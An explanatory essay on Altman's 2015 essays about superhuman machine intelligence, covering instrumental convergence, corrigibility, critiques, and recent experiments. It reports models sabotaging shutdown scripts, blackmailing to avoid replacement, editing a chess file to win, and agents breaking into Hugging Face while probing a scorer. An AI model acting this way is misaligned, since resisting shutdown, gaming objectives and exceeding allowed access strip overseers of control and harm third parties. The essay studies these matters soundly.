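# Sam Altman's 2015 essays on the threat of machine intelligence

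## Who wrote the essays, when, and in what company

Sam Altman, an American entrepreneur and investor, published two short essays, *Machine intelligence, part 1* and *Machine intelligence, part 2*, on his personal blog in early 2015. In the first, he wrote that the development of machines that surpass human intelligence is probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In the second, he asked governments to regulate that development. People still read the essays largely because Altman went on to lead OpenAI, a laboratory for advanced AI. He and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, became its co-chairs when it launched in December 2015, and Altman has been its chief executive since 2019, apart from a few days in 2023.

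Altman was 29 when he wrote the essays. He had dropped out of Stanford University after two years to co-found Loopt, a smartphone app for sharing one's location with friends. Loopt was in the first group of startups that Y Combinator funded, in the summer of 2005, and the payments company Green Dot bought it in 2012, according to Y Combinator's *Sam Altman on How to Build the Future* (2016). Y Combinator is a firm that invests small sums in many very young companies and coaches their founders. On 21 February 2014, its co-founder Paul Graham announced in *Sam Altman for President* that Altman would take over from him, because the firm needed to grow and Graham did not think he was the right person to grow it.

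When Altman wrote the essays, he had run Silicon Valley's best-known startup incubator for about a year. His experience with AI was older and more limited. In part 1 he mentions that he had been a student in Stanford's AI lab and cites one lesson from it, that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted. He also recalls that his undergraduate adviser became excited about the field again after brain research suggested that computer scientists might have only one algorithm left to find. He does not present these memories as research.

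### What he had already written about AI

Altman had already written about AI in a 2014 post titled *AI*. In a later post, *Policy for Growth and Innovation*, he gave seven answers to a question he said people in the US government kept asking him: how to encourage innovation. One answer was to cut regulation. He complained that bringing a new drug to market took 2.5 billion dollars and ten years, and that four companies he worked with had at least partly left the United States in 2014 because of regulatory trouble or export limits. But he wanted a lot more regulation in certain areas, "like development of AI". He had therefore called for AI regulation before he did so in March 2015, even though he did not favor regulation in general.

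*The Software Revolution*, from February 2015, contains more of the later argument. Altman compares software with the agricultural and industrial revolutions and worries that it will destroy jobs and concentrate power in small groups. He thinks people drew the wrong lesson about power from the atomic bomb. Enriching uranium for a bomb takes so much energy that in practice only nations could build one, but most technologies don't have that barrier. He names AI and synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms, including new diseases) as two of the biggest risks because small groups might use either to do vast harm. A few hundred people in an office building, with only laptops, might be able to create an AI that could end human life.

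In that post he argues that because nobody can outlaw the knowledge or stop technological progress, governments should legislate "sensible safeguards" and well-meaning people should stay technically ahead of the others. For example, vaccines might counter synthetic diseases, and perhaps a good AI could stop a bad one. A few weeks later, in part 2, he described both the danger and the remedy differently, and was plainly still working the problem out in public. There he thinks the most likely developer is a group with "a lot of resources", and he wants the first superhuman machine to detect rival systems but take no action against them.

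### When the two essays appeared

Altman announced at the top of part 1 that part 2 would follow the next day, but it appeared the following week. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of OpenAI* dates part 1 to Wednesday 25 February 2015. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported part 2 on the day it was published and described part 1 as a post from "last week". Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015), dated Friday 6 March, places part 2 in "this week". Together, these sources put part 2 between 1 and 6 March, so a citation that dates both essays to February is wrong about the second. The exact day and the reason for the delay remain unclear.

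Altman wrote the second essay first. He had planned to write only about what to do about the threat. He explains that when he showed drafts to a few people, it became clear that he first had to say why anyone should be afraid. He does not say whose reaction convinced him.

In Part 1, Altman argues that superhuman machine intelligence is something to fear. Such a machine would not have to be malevolent to kill everyone; it could be indifferent to people and wipe them out in pursuit of some other goal. He adds that staying in existence would help a machine achieve many such goals, and that programs have often surprised their makers. He is mostly uncertain about timing. Progress might look slow and then speed up sharply, or it might creep along almost unnoticed, and he finds it hard to hold a strong opinion on whether such a machine is ten years away or a hundred. He ends by criticizing people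 who accept that it would be very dangerous but assume that it is impossible or certainly far off, which he calls "sloppy, dangerous thinking".

Altman opens Part 2 by complaining that people had recently talked a lot about the danger but little about remedies. He blames the difficulty of the problem, more immediate troubles, and people's pride in believing that no machine will ever match their brains. He then asks the United States and every other government to regulate machine intelligence, and sketches rules that range from monitoring developers to funding safety research. He admits that the proposals are "not nearly specific enough" and offers them as the start of a conversation. He grants that machine intelligence could solve many of humanity's serious problems, but he does not regard that as the default outcome.

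His next post, *Technology predictions*, shows whom he thought he was arguing with. It lists confident forecasts that turned out badly, among them Lord Kelvin's on X-rays and Ernest Rutherford's on atomic power. Altman added the final entry himself, attributing to many otherwise smart people in 2015 the view that superhuman machine intelligence is "prima facie ridiculous".

### The year of Bostrom's book

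In part 1 Altman recommends one book, *Superintelligence* (2014) by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, as the best thing he had seen on the topic. The book had changed the subject's standing within months. Brundage (2015), reviewing it for the journal *Futures*, wrote that earlier work on long-term AI risk had mostly appeared in conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and journalistic books, and judged Bostrom's treatment clearer and more rigorous than any of it. In July 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian nonprofit that works on the problem, wrote in *An Astounding Year* (2015) that long-term questions about smarter-than-human AI had not been part of mainstream discussion when the book came out a year earlier. MIRI had an interest in saying so, but Brundage's account of the earlier literature agrees with it.

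Other famous people had already warned about AI. The physicist Stephen Hawking did so with several co-authors in April 2014, Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" that October, and Bill Gates spoke up on 28 January 2015. These dates come from Timelines Wiki and the references of *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019). Reporters treated Altman's essays as another such warning. VentureBeat and Dataconomy both grouped him with Musk and Gates, and Dataconomy used the word "bandwagon" in its headline. That is fair to the warning itself, since Altman was late and made no claim to originality, but less fair to part 2, where he set out to supply the remedies he thought the discussion lacked.

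### The people who read the drafts

At the end of part 2, Altman thanks seven people for reading drafts of both posts. He singles out Dario Amodei ("especially Dario"); the other six are Geoff Ralston, Paul Buchheit, Patrick Collison, Matt Bush, Luke Muehlhauser and Holden Karnofsky. He does not give their affiliations.

Altman knew several of the people who read his drafts through work. Buchheit, the creator of Gmail, and Ralston, an early builder of web mail, were partners at Y Combinator, and Ralston became its president after Altman left. Collison ran Stripe, a payments company that Y Combinator had funded. Stripe's chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, announced in May 2015 that he was leaving, and became chief technology officer of OpenAI. It is unclear what Matt Bush did in 2015 or how he came to read the drafts.

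Muehlhauser, Karnofsky and Amodei knew the subject of the essays from their own work. Muehlhauser was the executive director of MIRI, so his job was to make the case that Altman makes in part 1. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and was building up the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that had begun to look at risks from AI. In 2012 he had written a long and well-known critique of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, so Altman's readers included both the head of that organisation and one of its more careful critics. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board.

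Amodei was a machine-learning researcher at the Silicon Valley laboratory of Baidu, the Chinese search company. Timelines Wiki lists him among the guests at a dinner that Altman arranged around July 2015 to talk about starting an AI research organisation. He joined OpenAI in 2016, rose to lead its research, and left to co-found its rival Anthropic in 2021. His contribution to the essays is unknown. Thanking someone for reading drafts doesn't prove that the reader agreed with them, and "especially" could mean anything from a few corrections to the substance of an argument. The list does show that, before OpenAI existed, Altman was in touch with people who worked on AI risk and had shown them his reasoning.

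### The terms

*Superhuman machine intelligence*, or SMI, is Altman's name for the thing he fears. He prefers "machine" to "artificial" because "artificial" suggests something unreal or not very good. He never defines SMI exactly. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) quotes a definition that the statistician I. J. Good had offered half a century before Altman's essays, a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A chess program that beats every grandmaster would not meet this definition, because it would also have to outdo the best mathematicians, engineers and negotiators. Bostrom's *superintelligence* is close to this, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Without a definition from Altman, reporters supplied their own. VentureBeat described SMI as machines that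 get smarter on their own and have more computing power than humans in many capacities, which makes self-improvement part of the definition when it is only one possible route to SMI.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. An asteroid that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, while a plague that killed a tenth of the world's population would be terrible but not existential if the survivors could rebuild. Altman relies on the same distinction when he ranks superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) as a greater threat than an engineered virus, which he thinks is more certain to come but unlikely to kill everyone.

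Altman writes that most AI programs have a *fitness function*, the quantity the program tries to maximize. Other writers call it an objective or a reward function. For a program that plays a video game, it might be the score. The program has no other standard of success, so an odd trick with the controls counts as better play if it earns more points than playing the game as its designers intended.

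An *instrumental subgoal* is something that helps achieve almost any other goal. A robot built only to fetch coffee can't do so if it is switched off, so staying on helps it complete the task, even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival. Altman's term is "useful subgoal", and his example is survival and reproduction. Acquiring money and raw materials is another, since most plans go better with more of them.

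*Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which an AI system improves itself and the improved system then makes the next improvement. For example, a program might rewrite its own learning method, become a somewhat better programmer, and then find a further change that its earlier version could not have found. Whether the process speeds up or slows to a stop depends on how much each round adds to the system's ability to carry out the next one. The term is also used more loosely for AI tools that help human researchers build better AI. Altman separated the two in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), where he called the assisted kind only "a larval version" of recursive self-improvement.

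### What AI could do in early 2015

The AI systems of 2015 were far from the machine intelligence the essays warn about. In a footnote to part 2, Altman cites two results that had surprised him. Programs could write captions for photographs of complex scenes, and a program could beat people at video games it had never seen before, using only a view of the screen and access to the controls. The captioning programs used neural networks, which are connected layers of simple calculations that adjust to fit example data. The game player combined a neural network with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats the ones that earn rewards.

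The games were old Atari titles, and the program came from DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. DeepMind published the results in *Nature* in February 2015, the month of part 1. Altman makes the program sound somewhat more impressive than it was. It also received the score, which served as its fitness function, and it practised each game for the equivalent of weeks of continuous play. It did well at many of the games and badly at those that require long planning. Still, the same design had learned dozens of different games without anyone programming in their rules, and Altman wrote that he was always surprised how unimpressed most people seemed.

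Altman named unsupervised learning, which is learning from raw data with no labels and no score, as the weaker point, though many researchers he had spoken to were optimistic about it. He thought it was probably critical to replicating human intelligence. His overall view of the field was less settled than it appears in the footnote. In part 1 he conceded that forty years had brought little progress on the parts of machine intelligence that seemed really hard, including learning, and that basic search with a lot of computing power had "just worked better than expected". About a week later he singled out two results, both in learning.

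## The argument that an indifferent machine could wipe out humanity

Altman never sets out his case for danger as a formal argument. He scatters it over the first half of part 1, between a book recommendation and a remark about aliens. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. People will very likely build SMI at some point.
2. Such a machine need not wish people harm. More probably it would not care about them much either way.
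3. Most goals could make use of resources that humans now use, and some goals would go better with no humans around.
4. Survival helps a program satisfy many different fitness functions, so a machine may pursue it even if nobody asked it to.
5. Programs often satisfy their fitness functions in ways nobody predicted.
6. Therefore SMI could wipe out humanity while pursuing some other goal.

These premises show only that an indifferent machine could wipe out humanity. Altman's opening claim, that SMI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, is much stronger, and critics have mostly objected that the first claim doesn't establish the second.

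### Where the premises come from

Altman names only Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as a source, but most of the argument is older than that book. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI system with a harmless goal could still be harmful, because advanced systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and gather resources. He called these tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

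In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute talk on the paper, Omohundro gives the example of a robot that only plays chess. Like a robot that only fetches coffee, it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. More matter, energy and time would help it play chess, and nothing in its goal makes it care whom it hurts to get them. Omohundro compared the result to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", although nobody had built malice into the robot.

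Most people now discuss the idea in the form Bostrom (2012) gave it in *The Superintelligent Will*. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, so a machine could excel at all three while aiming only to calculate the decimals of pi. He argues that even if there are moral truths that would move any fully rational being, a brilliant planner might lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

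This thesis supports Altman's idea of an indifferent machine, but only as a possibility. When Altman calls indifference the "more probable scenario", he is comparing it with the evil machine of science fiction. To support his conclusion, he would need to compare an indifferent machine with a benevolent one, which he doesn't do.

The premises about resources and survival come from Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that many intelligent agents will probably pursue the same instrumental subgoals, because these are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations. Altman writes that a machine might remove people because it could use what they use, or because it might be safer without them. Bostrom gives the same two reasons in a footnote: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources."

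Bostrom also explains why a machine with a limited goal might keep acquiring resources. Suppose a machine has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use spare resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if acquiring resources has no drawback for the machine and it has no better use for them, it keeps acquiring more.

He attaches conditions that Altman omits. An agent without the technology to gather resources easily may not try to, and the reasoning gets more complicated when the agent faces rivals of similar strength. Survival matters to an agent whose goal extends into the future, but software that can copy itself may place little value on preserving any particular copy.

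Altman relies less on others for the remaining premises. Omohundro and Bostrom both ask what an advanced system would do, but neither tries to show that anyone will build one. Altman finds it "extremely hard to believe" that SMI isn't very likely to arrive eventually, and gives his reasons in his discussion of timing. The premise about unpredicted behavior comes from his time in the Stanford lab, but he gives no example.

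Researchers now call such behavior *specification gaming*, scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designers did not intend. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, retells two cases. One program was rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and was rewarded for how high the top of the red brick was when the program let go. Instead, it stood the red brick on end and let it fall.

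Altman illustrates the argument with hand-washing. People wash their hands without ill will toward bacteria; they just don't want bacteria to get in the way of their plans. The comparison explains well how something can kill on a large scale without hatred. It fits the idea of humans as an obstacle better than the idea of humans as raw material, since hand-washing removes bacteria rather than putting them to use. But hand-washing has not come close to wiping out bacteria, and nobody needs it to. To show that a machine would kill everyone, and not only the people in its way, Altman also needs to claim that its goals would take up the whole planet or that any surviving humans would remain a threat worth removing.

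### Why people could not correct the fault in time

The tomato program did no damage. Its makers saw what it was doing and could change the reward. Altman needs to explain why people would not catch and correct SMI in the same way, but part 1 barely does. He writes that progress might suddenly "go vertical" and that things could then get out of control very quickly. Speed would make correction harder, but a machine that developed slowly could be just as dangerous if it hid the fault or resisted correction.

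Omohundro and Bostrom supply most of what is missing. Omohundro argues that a system will treat any barrier to changing its own software as a problem to solve if the change would serve its goals. If a designer gave it a revulsion to editing its own code, it might build a second program to do the editing. Bostrom adds that a machine has a reason to protect its present goals, because if engineers replace them, nobody will be pursuing the old ones. Such a machine lacks what is now called *corrigibility*, the property of letting its makers correct it or shut it down.

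Bostrom's pi machine also shows why testing might fail. The machine cooperates with people as long as that gets it more decimals, then turns against them once it expects to calculate more by destroying the human species. Its goal stays the same throughout, but engineers who examined it in the earlier period would have found a helpful machine. Thorstad rejects the wider argument but grants that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would gain nothing by announcing it.

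These additions can be challenged too. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, a perfectly rational machine could let an engineer rewrite its objective. That would remove one reason for the machine to resist correction, but it might still have reason to avoid being unplugged.

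Altman also doesn't explain how a machine would get the means to wipe out humanity. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, wrote that a power-hungry AI without human cooperation would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam on a machine that designs a faster chip and then has to wait for someone to build the factory. Altman partly agrees, since he thinks a machine that can build killer robots without human help is probably still somewhat far away. But people freely give useful software the kind of cooperation Pinker has in mind, connecting it to networks, bank accounts and other machines because that makes it more valuable to them.

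### "Greatest threat" as a ranking

Altman ranks SMI above an engineered virus that he considers "more certain to happen", so he must be ranking threats by their chance of causing extinction. That chance depends on how likely the disaster is and how likely it is to kill everyone if it happens. The figures below are invented to show how the two combine.

| Invented figures | Engineered virus | SMI out of control |
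|---|---|---|
| Chance that the disaster happens this century | 20% | 2% |
| Chance that it kills everyone, if it happens | 0.1% | 25% |
| Chance of extinction (the two multiplied) | 0.02% | 0.5% |

In this example the virus is ten times as likely to strike, but the machine is 25 times as likely to end humanity, so Altman's ranking is consistent with his concession about the virus. Ranking a threat as the greatest doesn't mean it is likely to end humanity, since the greatest threat in the table has only a 1 in 200 chance of killing everyone.

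Ranking the two threats by expected deaths among people now alive can put the virus ahead of the machine. Suppose the virus has a 20 percent chance of coming and would kill 500 million people on average. That amounts to 100 million expected deaths. If the machine has a 0.5 percent chance of killing all eight billion people alive and otherwise kills nobody, the figure is 40 million. Someone who cared most about whether humanity has a future would still put the machine first, as Altman does.

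The ranking depends heavily on the 25 percent. If it fell below 1 percent and nothing else changed, the virus would be the greater extinction threat as well. Altman gives no figure, and none follows from his premises. He hints at why he thinks it is high when he refers to "every human in the universe". A settlement on Mars might escape a virus on Earth, but an intelligent machine could follow people there.

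He adds that most of the other big threats are already widely feared. That is a good reason to write about SMI, but it has no bearing on whether SMI is the greater threat.

### Evolution and the Fermi paradox

Two passages in part 1 weaken the argument. In one, Altman writes that evolution will continue, that humans may go away if they are no longer the "most-fit species", and that this would in some sense be "the system working as designed". Evolution has no design, and fitness in biology means success at leaving descendants in a particular environment, not intelligence. Bacteria have done very well alongside much cleverer organisms. The passage also makes SMI look like a rival species with an inborn urge to multiply, while the rest of the argument is strong because it doesn't assume such an urge.

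Altman then says he feels people should fight because he is "a human programmed to survive and reproduce", which is an odd reason. If that were the whole case, a machine programmed the same way would have an equally good one. He doesn't mention the ordinary and much better reason, that billions of people would lose their lives and everything they care about.

In the other passage, he cites the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the universe seems old and large enough to hold many civilizations, yet nobody has seen a sign of one. One of his "top 4 favorite explanations" is that biological intelligence always ends up creating machine intelligence, which wipes out its makers and then "for some reason" makes itself undetectable.

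The phrase "for some reason" leaves an important step unexplained. Killing the makers would explain why nobody hears from them, but the machines would still be there, and by Altman's own premise about resources they should be busy and conspicuous. Bostrom likewise expects a superintelligence without rivals to send out self-copying probes and surround its home planet with a growing sphere of infrastructure, expanding at some fraction of the speed of light. If many civilizations had built such machines, we should see more activity in the sky than if they had simply died out. The silence is therefore slight evidence against such machines having arisen nearby.

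The explanation works only if almost every machine in almost every civilization decides to hide. Hiding might be a sensible response to some of the strategic problems that machines face when they are unsure whether they have powerful rivals, and Bostrom admits that nobody fully understands those problems. Altman offers the idea as a favorite, not as proof, and the rest of part 1 doesn't depend on it.

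### Whether intelligence brings a drive to dominate

Pinker's main objection is that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with motivation. He writes that jet planes fly better than eagles, yet nobody worries that they will swoop down and seize cattle. He argues that humans have both intelligence and a desire to dominate rivals because both came from natural selection, which is competitive, and that a designed system need not have that desire. Tony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, argued similarly in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They wrote that AI systems never had to evolve, so they never needed a survival instinct, and that intelligence doesn't produce a drive for domination any more than horns do.

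This is a valid criticism of the idea that robots turn ambitious as they get smarter. It applies to Altman's passage on evolution but not to most of his argument, in which he agrees that intelligence and goals are separate and derives the danger from a machine having any goal at all.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued this point with LeCun and Zador in an online exchange recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a toy world in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. Delivery earns 1 point, and a person will switch the robot off on the way with probability *p*. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected score is 1 − *p*. If it first presses a button that disables the person, its expected score is 1. Pressing the button is therefore better whenever *p* is above zero, even though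 nobody has programmed the robot to hate people or want to live.

LeCun answered that only very stupid designers would leave out safeguards. In the toy world, a safeguard could be a penalty of *c* points for disabling a person. Pressing the button then scores 1 − *c*, which beats 1 − *p* only if the penalty is smaller than the chance of being switched off. A penalty of one full point always prevents the attack. Zador objected that people would retaliate, which has the same effect. If attacking gives them a chance *r* of stopping the robot, the robot gains from it only when *r* is smaller than *p*. Russell's mathematics is correct, but his result depends on attacks carrying no penalty or risk for the robot.

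The dispute is therefore about whether designers can assign the right penalty to every serious harm before a system becomes powerful. Retaliation helps little, since *r* shrinks as the machine gets stronger. LeCun thought designers could set the penalties and correct them as problems appeared, and pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks. Russell took the same fact as evidence for his side, because a company full of capable engineers had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who moderated the exchange, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not.

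Bengio also asked how anyone could guarantee that no single person would act stupidly or greedily. Altman had the same worry in 2015, when he predicted that someone would probably try to give a program the fitness function "survive and reproduce". Sensible engineers would include safeguards, but that wouldn't stop someone else from leaving them out.

Pinker also calls the stories about misread goals self-refuting, because they require a machine clever enough to rewire brains but too dim to understand what people meant. This argument is harder to answer now than when he made it. The older reply, which follows from the orthogonality thesis, is that a machine might understand the request perfectly and still pursue the literal objective, because that is what it optimizes. Thorstad replies that modern language models do not receive their goals as a line of code. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model,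 to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumors to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer counts against the crudest stories, but it is weak evidence of how a system would act while working toward a goal, because the model was only answering a question about an obvious atrocity.

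### Whether a useful subgoal leads to catastrophe

Philosophers have recently attacked instrumental convergence itself. Thorstad separates claims that Bostrom's definition combines. Power may be useful for many goals even if not many agents pursue it, and agents may pursue some power without seeking so much that humanity permanently loses control. He writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

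Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes the same complaint in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), saying that a person you send for coffee doesn't start by accumulating all the world's resources. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a related objection, that a nation-state seeking power will not necessarily destroy all its competitors, because it may care at least a little about the welfare of people elsewhere.

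Human restraint is a doubtful guide to how SMI would behave. People who fetch coffee and don't rob banks have many other values, and the dispute is over whether SMI would have them too. But Thorstad is right that the burden of proof is on Altman. Altman's premises establish that survival and resources would be useful to a machine. For his argument to end in extinction, the machine must also care so little about people that almost any gain outweighs their lives, which he assumes when he calls it indifferent.

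Formal work so far offers some support to both sides. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines agents with randomly selected desires and finds that rationality pushes them toward certain choices, including those that preserve their desires. He does not count power-seeking among these tendencies. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also starts from random goals and concludes that there is some truth in the claim that such agents would seek power.

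Tarsney's result is limited because it is often impossible to tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. A gold mine and a laboratory, for example, are useful for different things. The prediction that agents will seek power is stronger when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because that serves almost any goal. Altman's SMI is such an agent, so Tarsney's result, the best recent defense of his premise, applies to the case he cared about. Tarsney leaves open whether training could reliably remove the tendency to seek power.

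### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

In 2015 the evidence for Altman's last two premises was mostly thought experiments and anecdotes about simple programs. Researchers have since tested much more capable systems.

Bondarenko and colleagues (2025), of the nonprofit Palisade Research, told language models to win a game against a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer that ran it. Some models edited the file that stored the position of the pieces instead of playing normally. OpenAI's o1-preview tried something like this in about 37 percent of games and DeepSeek's R1 in about 11 percent. Older models such as GPT-4o did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. The researchers did not tell the models to win fairly, so the test clearly shows the gap between a stated and an intended objective, but it is much weaker evidence of how often models exploit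 such gaps in ordinary work.

Palisade also tested whether models would allow a shutdown. A model solved simple mathematics problems one at a time, and partway through it was told that the computer would shut down when the model requested the next problem. In the first results, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) later reported sabotage rates of up to 97 percent for some newer models in some versions of the test.

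The models had also been instructed to finish the problems, so their resistance may not show a survival drive. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, explicitly told the models they examined that obeying the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. Schlatter and colleagues still found some interference under explicit instructions, so ambiguity may not explain all of it. Whether the models have a survival drive matters less to Altman's argument, which assumes that a machine will protect itself in order to finish its task. A model that disables a shutdown script to reach the next mathematics problem fits that description quite well.

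In *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic (2025) gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's own model, tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs. The researchers had deliberately removed most of the less harmful options. In a further test, Claude attempted blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in under 7 percent of those where it stated that it was being tested.

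The wording of a test can decide its result. Quanta Magazine reviewed the transcripts of an earlier Apollo Research experiment, often retold as the story of a chatbot that copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced. The researchers had told the model to achieve its goal "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered. They had also given it a company email that explained the shutdown and how the model might copy itself. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, nevertheless told an audience in 2025 that such a system really doesn't want to be shut down. Mitchell disagrees with him about survival instincts, but warns that a system with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic harm even if it were only playing a role.

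The most telling case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. METR inferred this from what the agents wrote and did. If the inference is right, the agents attacked a real company out of interest in their score, with no apparent hostility toward the company. That is close to what Altman described in 2015, though on a scale far short of extinction.

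## The argument that nobody can say how far off it is

Altman writes in part 1 that SMI is probably still "somewhat far away", and in part 2 that it is "probably still decades away". Yet he ends part 1 by accusing people who think SMI is impossible or definitely very far off of sloppy and dangerous thinking, a charge that can seem to apply to his own view.

His complaint, though, is about the certainty of "definitely", which rules out any chance of SMI arriving soon. Someone who thinks SMI is most likely forty years away can still give it a one in ten chance of arriving within ten years, and that chance is worth preparing for if the result could be extinction.

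Many AI researchers held about the same mixture of views. The philosopher Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and reported the results in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). They asked when a machine could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. According to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance by 2022, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075. When Altman wrote, those dates were seven, 25 and 60 years away.

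Only 31 percent of the people contacted replied, and people interested in the subject were probably more likely to answer. Still, a group drawn from the field's most cited authors gave the same dates as the whole sample. The question was about human-level machines, which SMI would have to surpass.

### Why the distance is hard to judge

Altman thinks people underrate progress because they keep changing the definition of machine intelligence. Once a program gets really good at chess, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* or driving, they decide that the problem was never that hard. People do this, but they have a point. Chess looked like a test of general intelligence until a program won by searching through huge numbers of moves, and that program could do nothing else. Altman grants that narrow machine intelligence is very different from the general kind. His observation removes one reason to think progress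 has been slow, but it doesn't show that progress has been fast.

He then compares people with chimpanzees, whose brains look fairly similar to ours even though their abilities are very different. If a small change in a brain can produce such a large change in ability, a program that seems hopelessly stupid might be one modest change away from matching us.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and people also get much of their ability from language and from what earlier generations taught them. Second, evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce an animal as capable as a chimpanzee. The step from there to humans may have been short, but no program in 2015 had a chimpanzee's general abilities, and a robot that could survive on its own in a forest would have astonished researchers.

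The idea that a single algorithm may underlie all intelligence supports a similar conclusion. Altman suggests that creativity, which critics say machines lack, may emerge when a few algorithms run with a lot of computing power. People dismiss AI programs as "cheap tricks", he writes, but human intelligence may itself be a combination of cheap tricks. If so, researchers don't have to reproduce the brain's abilities one at a time.

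But even if only one algorithm is missing, it could take a year or a century to find. Altman seems to know this, since he writes that we could be "completely off track" or one algorithm away. Ignorance of how intelligence works counts equally against confident claims that SMI is near and that it is far. To justify concern, Altman only needs to show that SMI has a real chance of arriving early, and his examples support that reasonably well.

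### The "double exponential"

Altman also has a more direct reason to expect a surprise. He calls the progress of machine intelligence "a double exponential function" because human-written programs and computing power are improving at an exponential rate, and self-improving software will improve itself at an exponential rate.

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period of time. Suppose programs improve as e^(at) and computers as e^(bt), where *t* is time and *a* and *b* are the growth rates. Their combined effect is

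e^(at) × e^(bt) = e^((a+b)t),

which is a single exponential with a higher rate. If programs become twice as efficient every two years and computers twice as fast every two years, the combination doubles every year. Self-improving software that contributes a third factor, e^(ct), raises the rate to *a* + *b* + *c*. Progress gets faster, but the function is still a single exponential.

In a double exponential, the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil had already used the phrase correctly. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he found that the computing speed a dollar could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Part of his explanation was that people spend more on improving computing as it becomes more useful. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*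 (2005), the mathematical appendix to his later book, put the resources going into computation at about a trillion dollars a year.

Recursive self-improvement can produce something faster still. Let *x* be a system's capability and suppose that it improves at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = *k* × *x*^*p*.

If *p* is 1, a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, and the result is an ordinary exponential. If *p* is 2, a system that is twice as capable improves four times as fast. Starting from *x* = 1, the solution is *x* = 1/(1 − *kt*), which reaches infinity when *t* = 1/*k*. For any *p* above 1, *x* also reaches infinity in a finite time. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, so that *p* is below 1, growth is slower than exponential.

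The table compares the four cases. Each starts at 1 and initially grows 10 percent a year. In the double exponential, the growth rate doubles every ten years.

| Years from the start | Improvement gets harder (*p* = ½) | Single exponential (*p* = 1) | Double exponential | Growth to infinity (*p* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.2 | infinite |
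| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | 76 | – |
| 30 | 6.3 | 20 | 24,000 | – |

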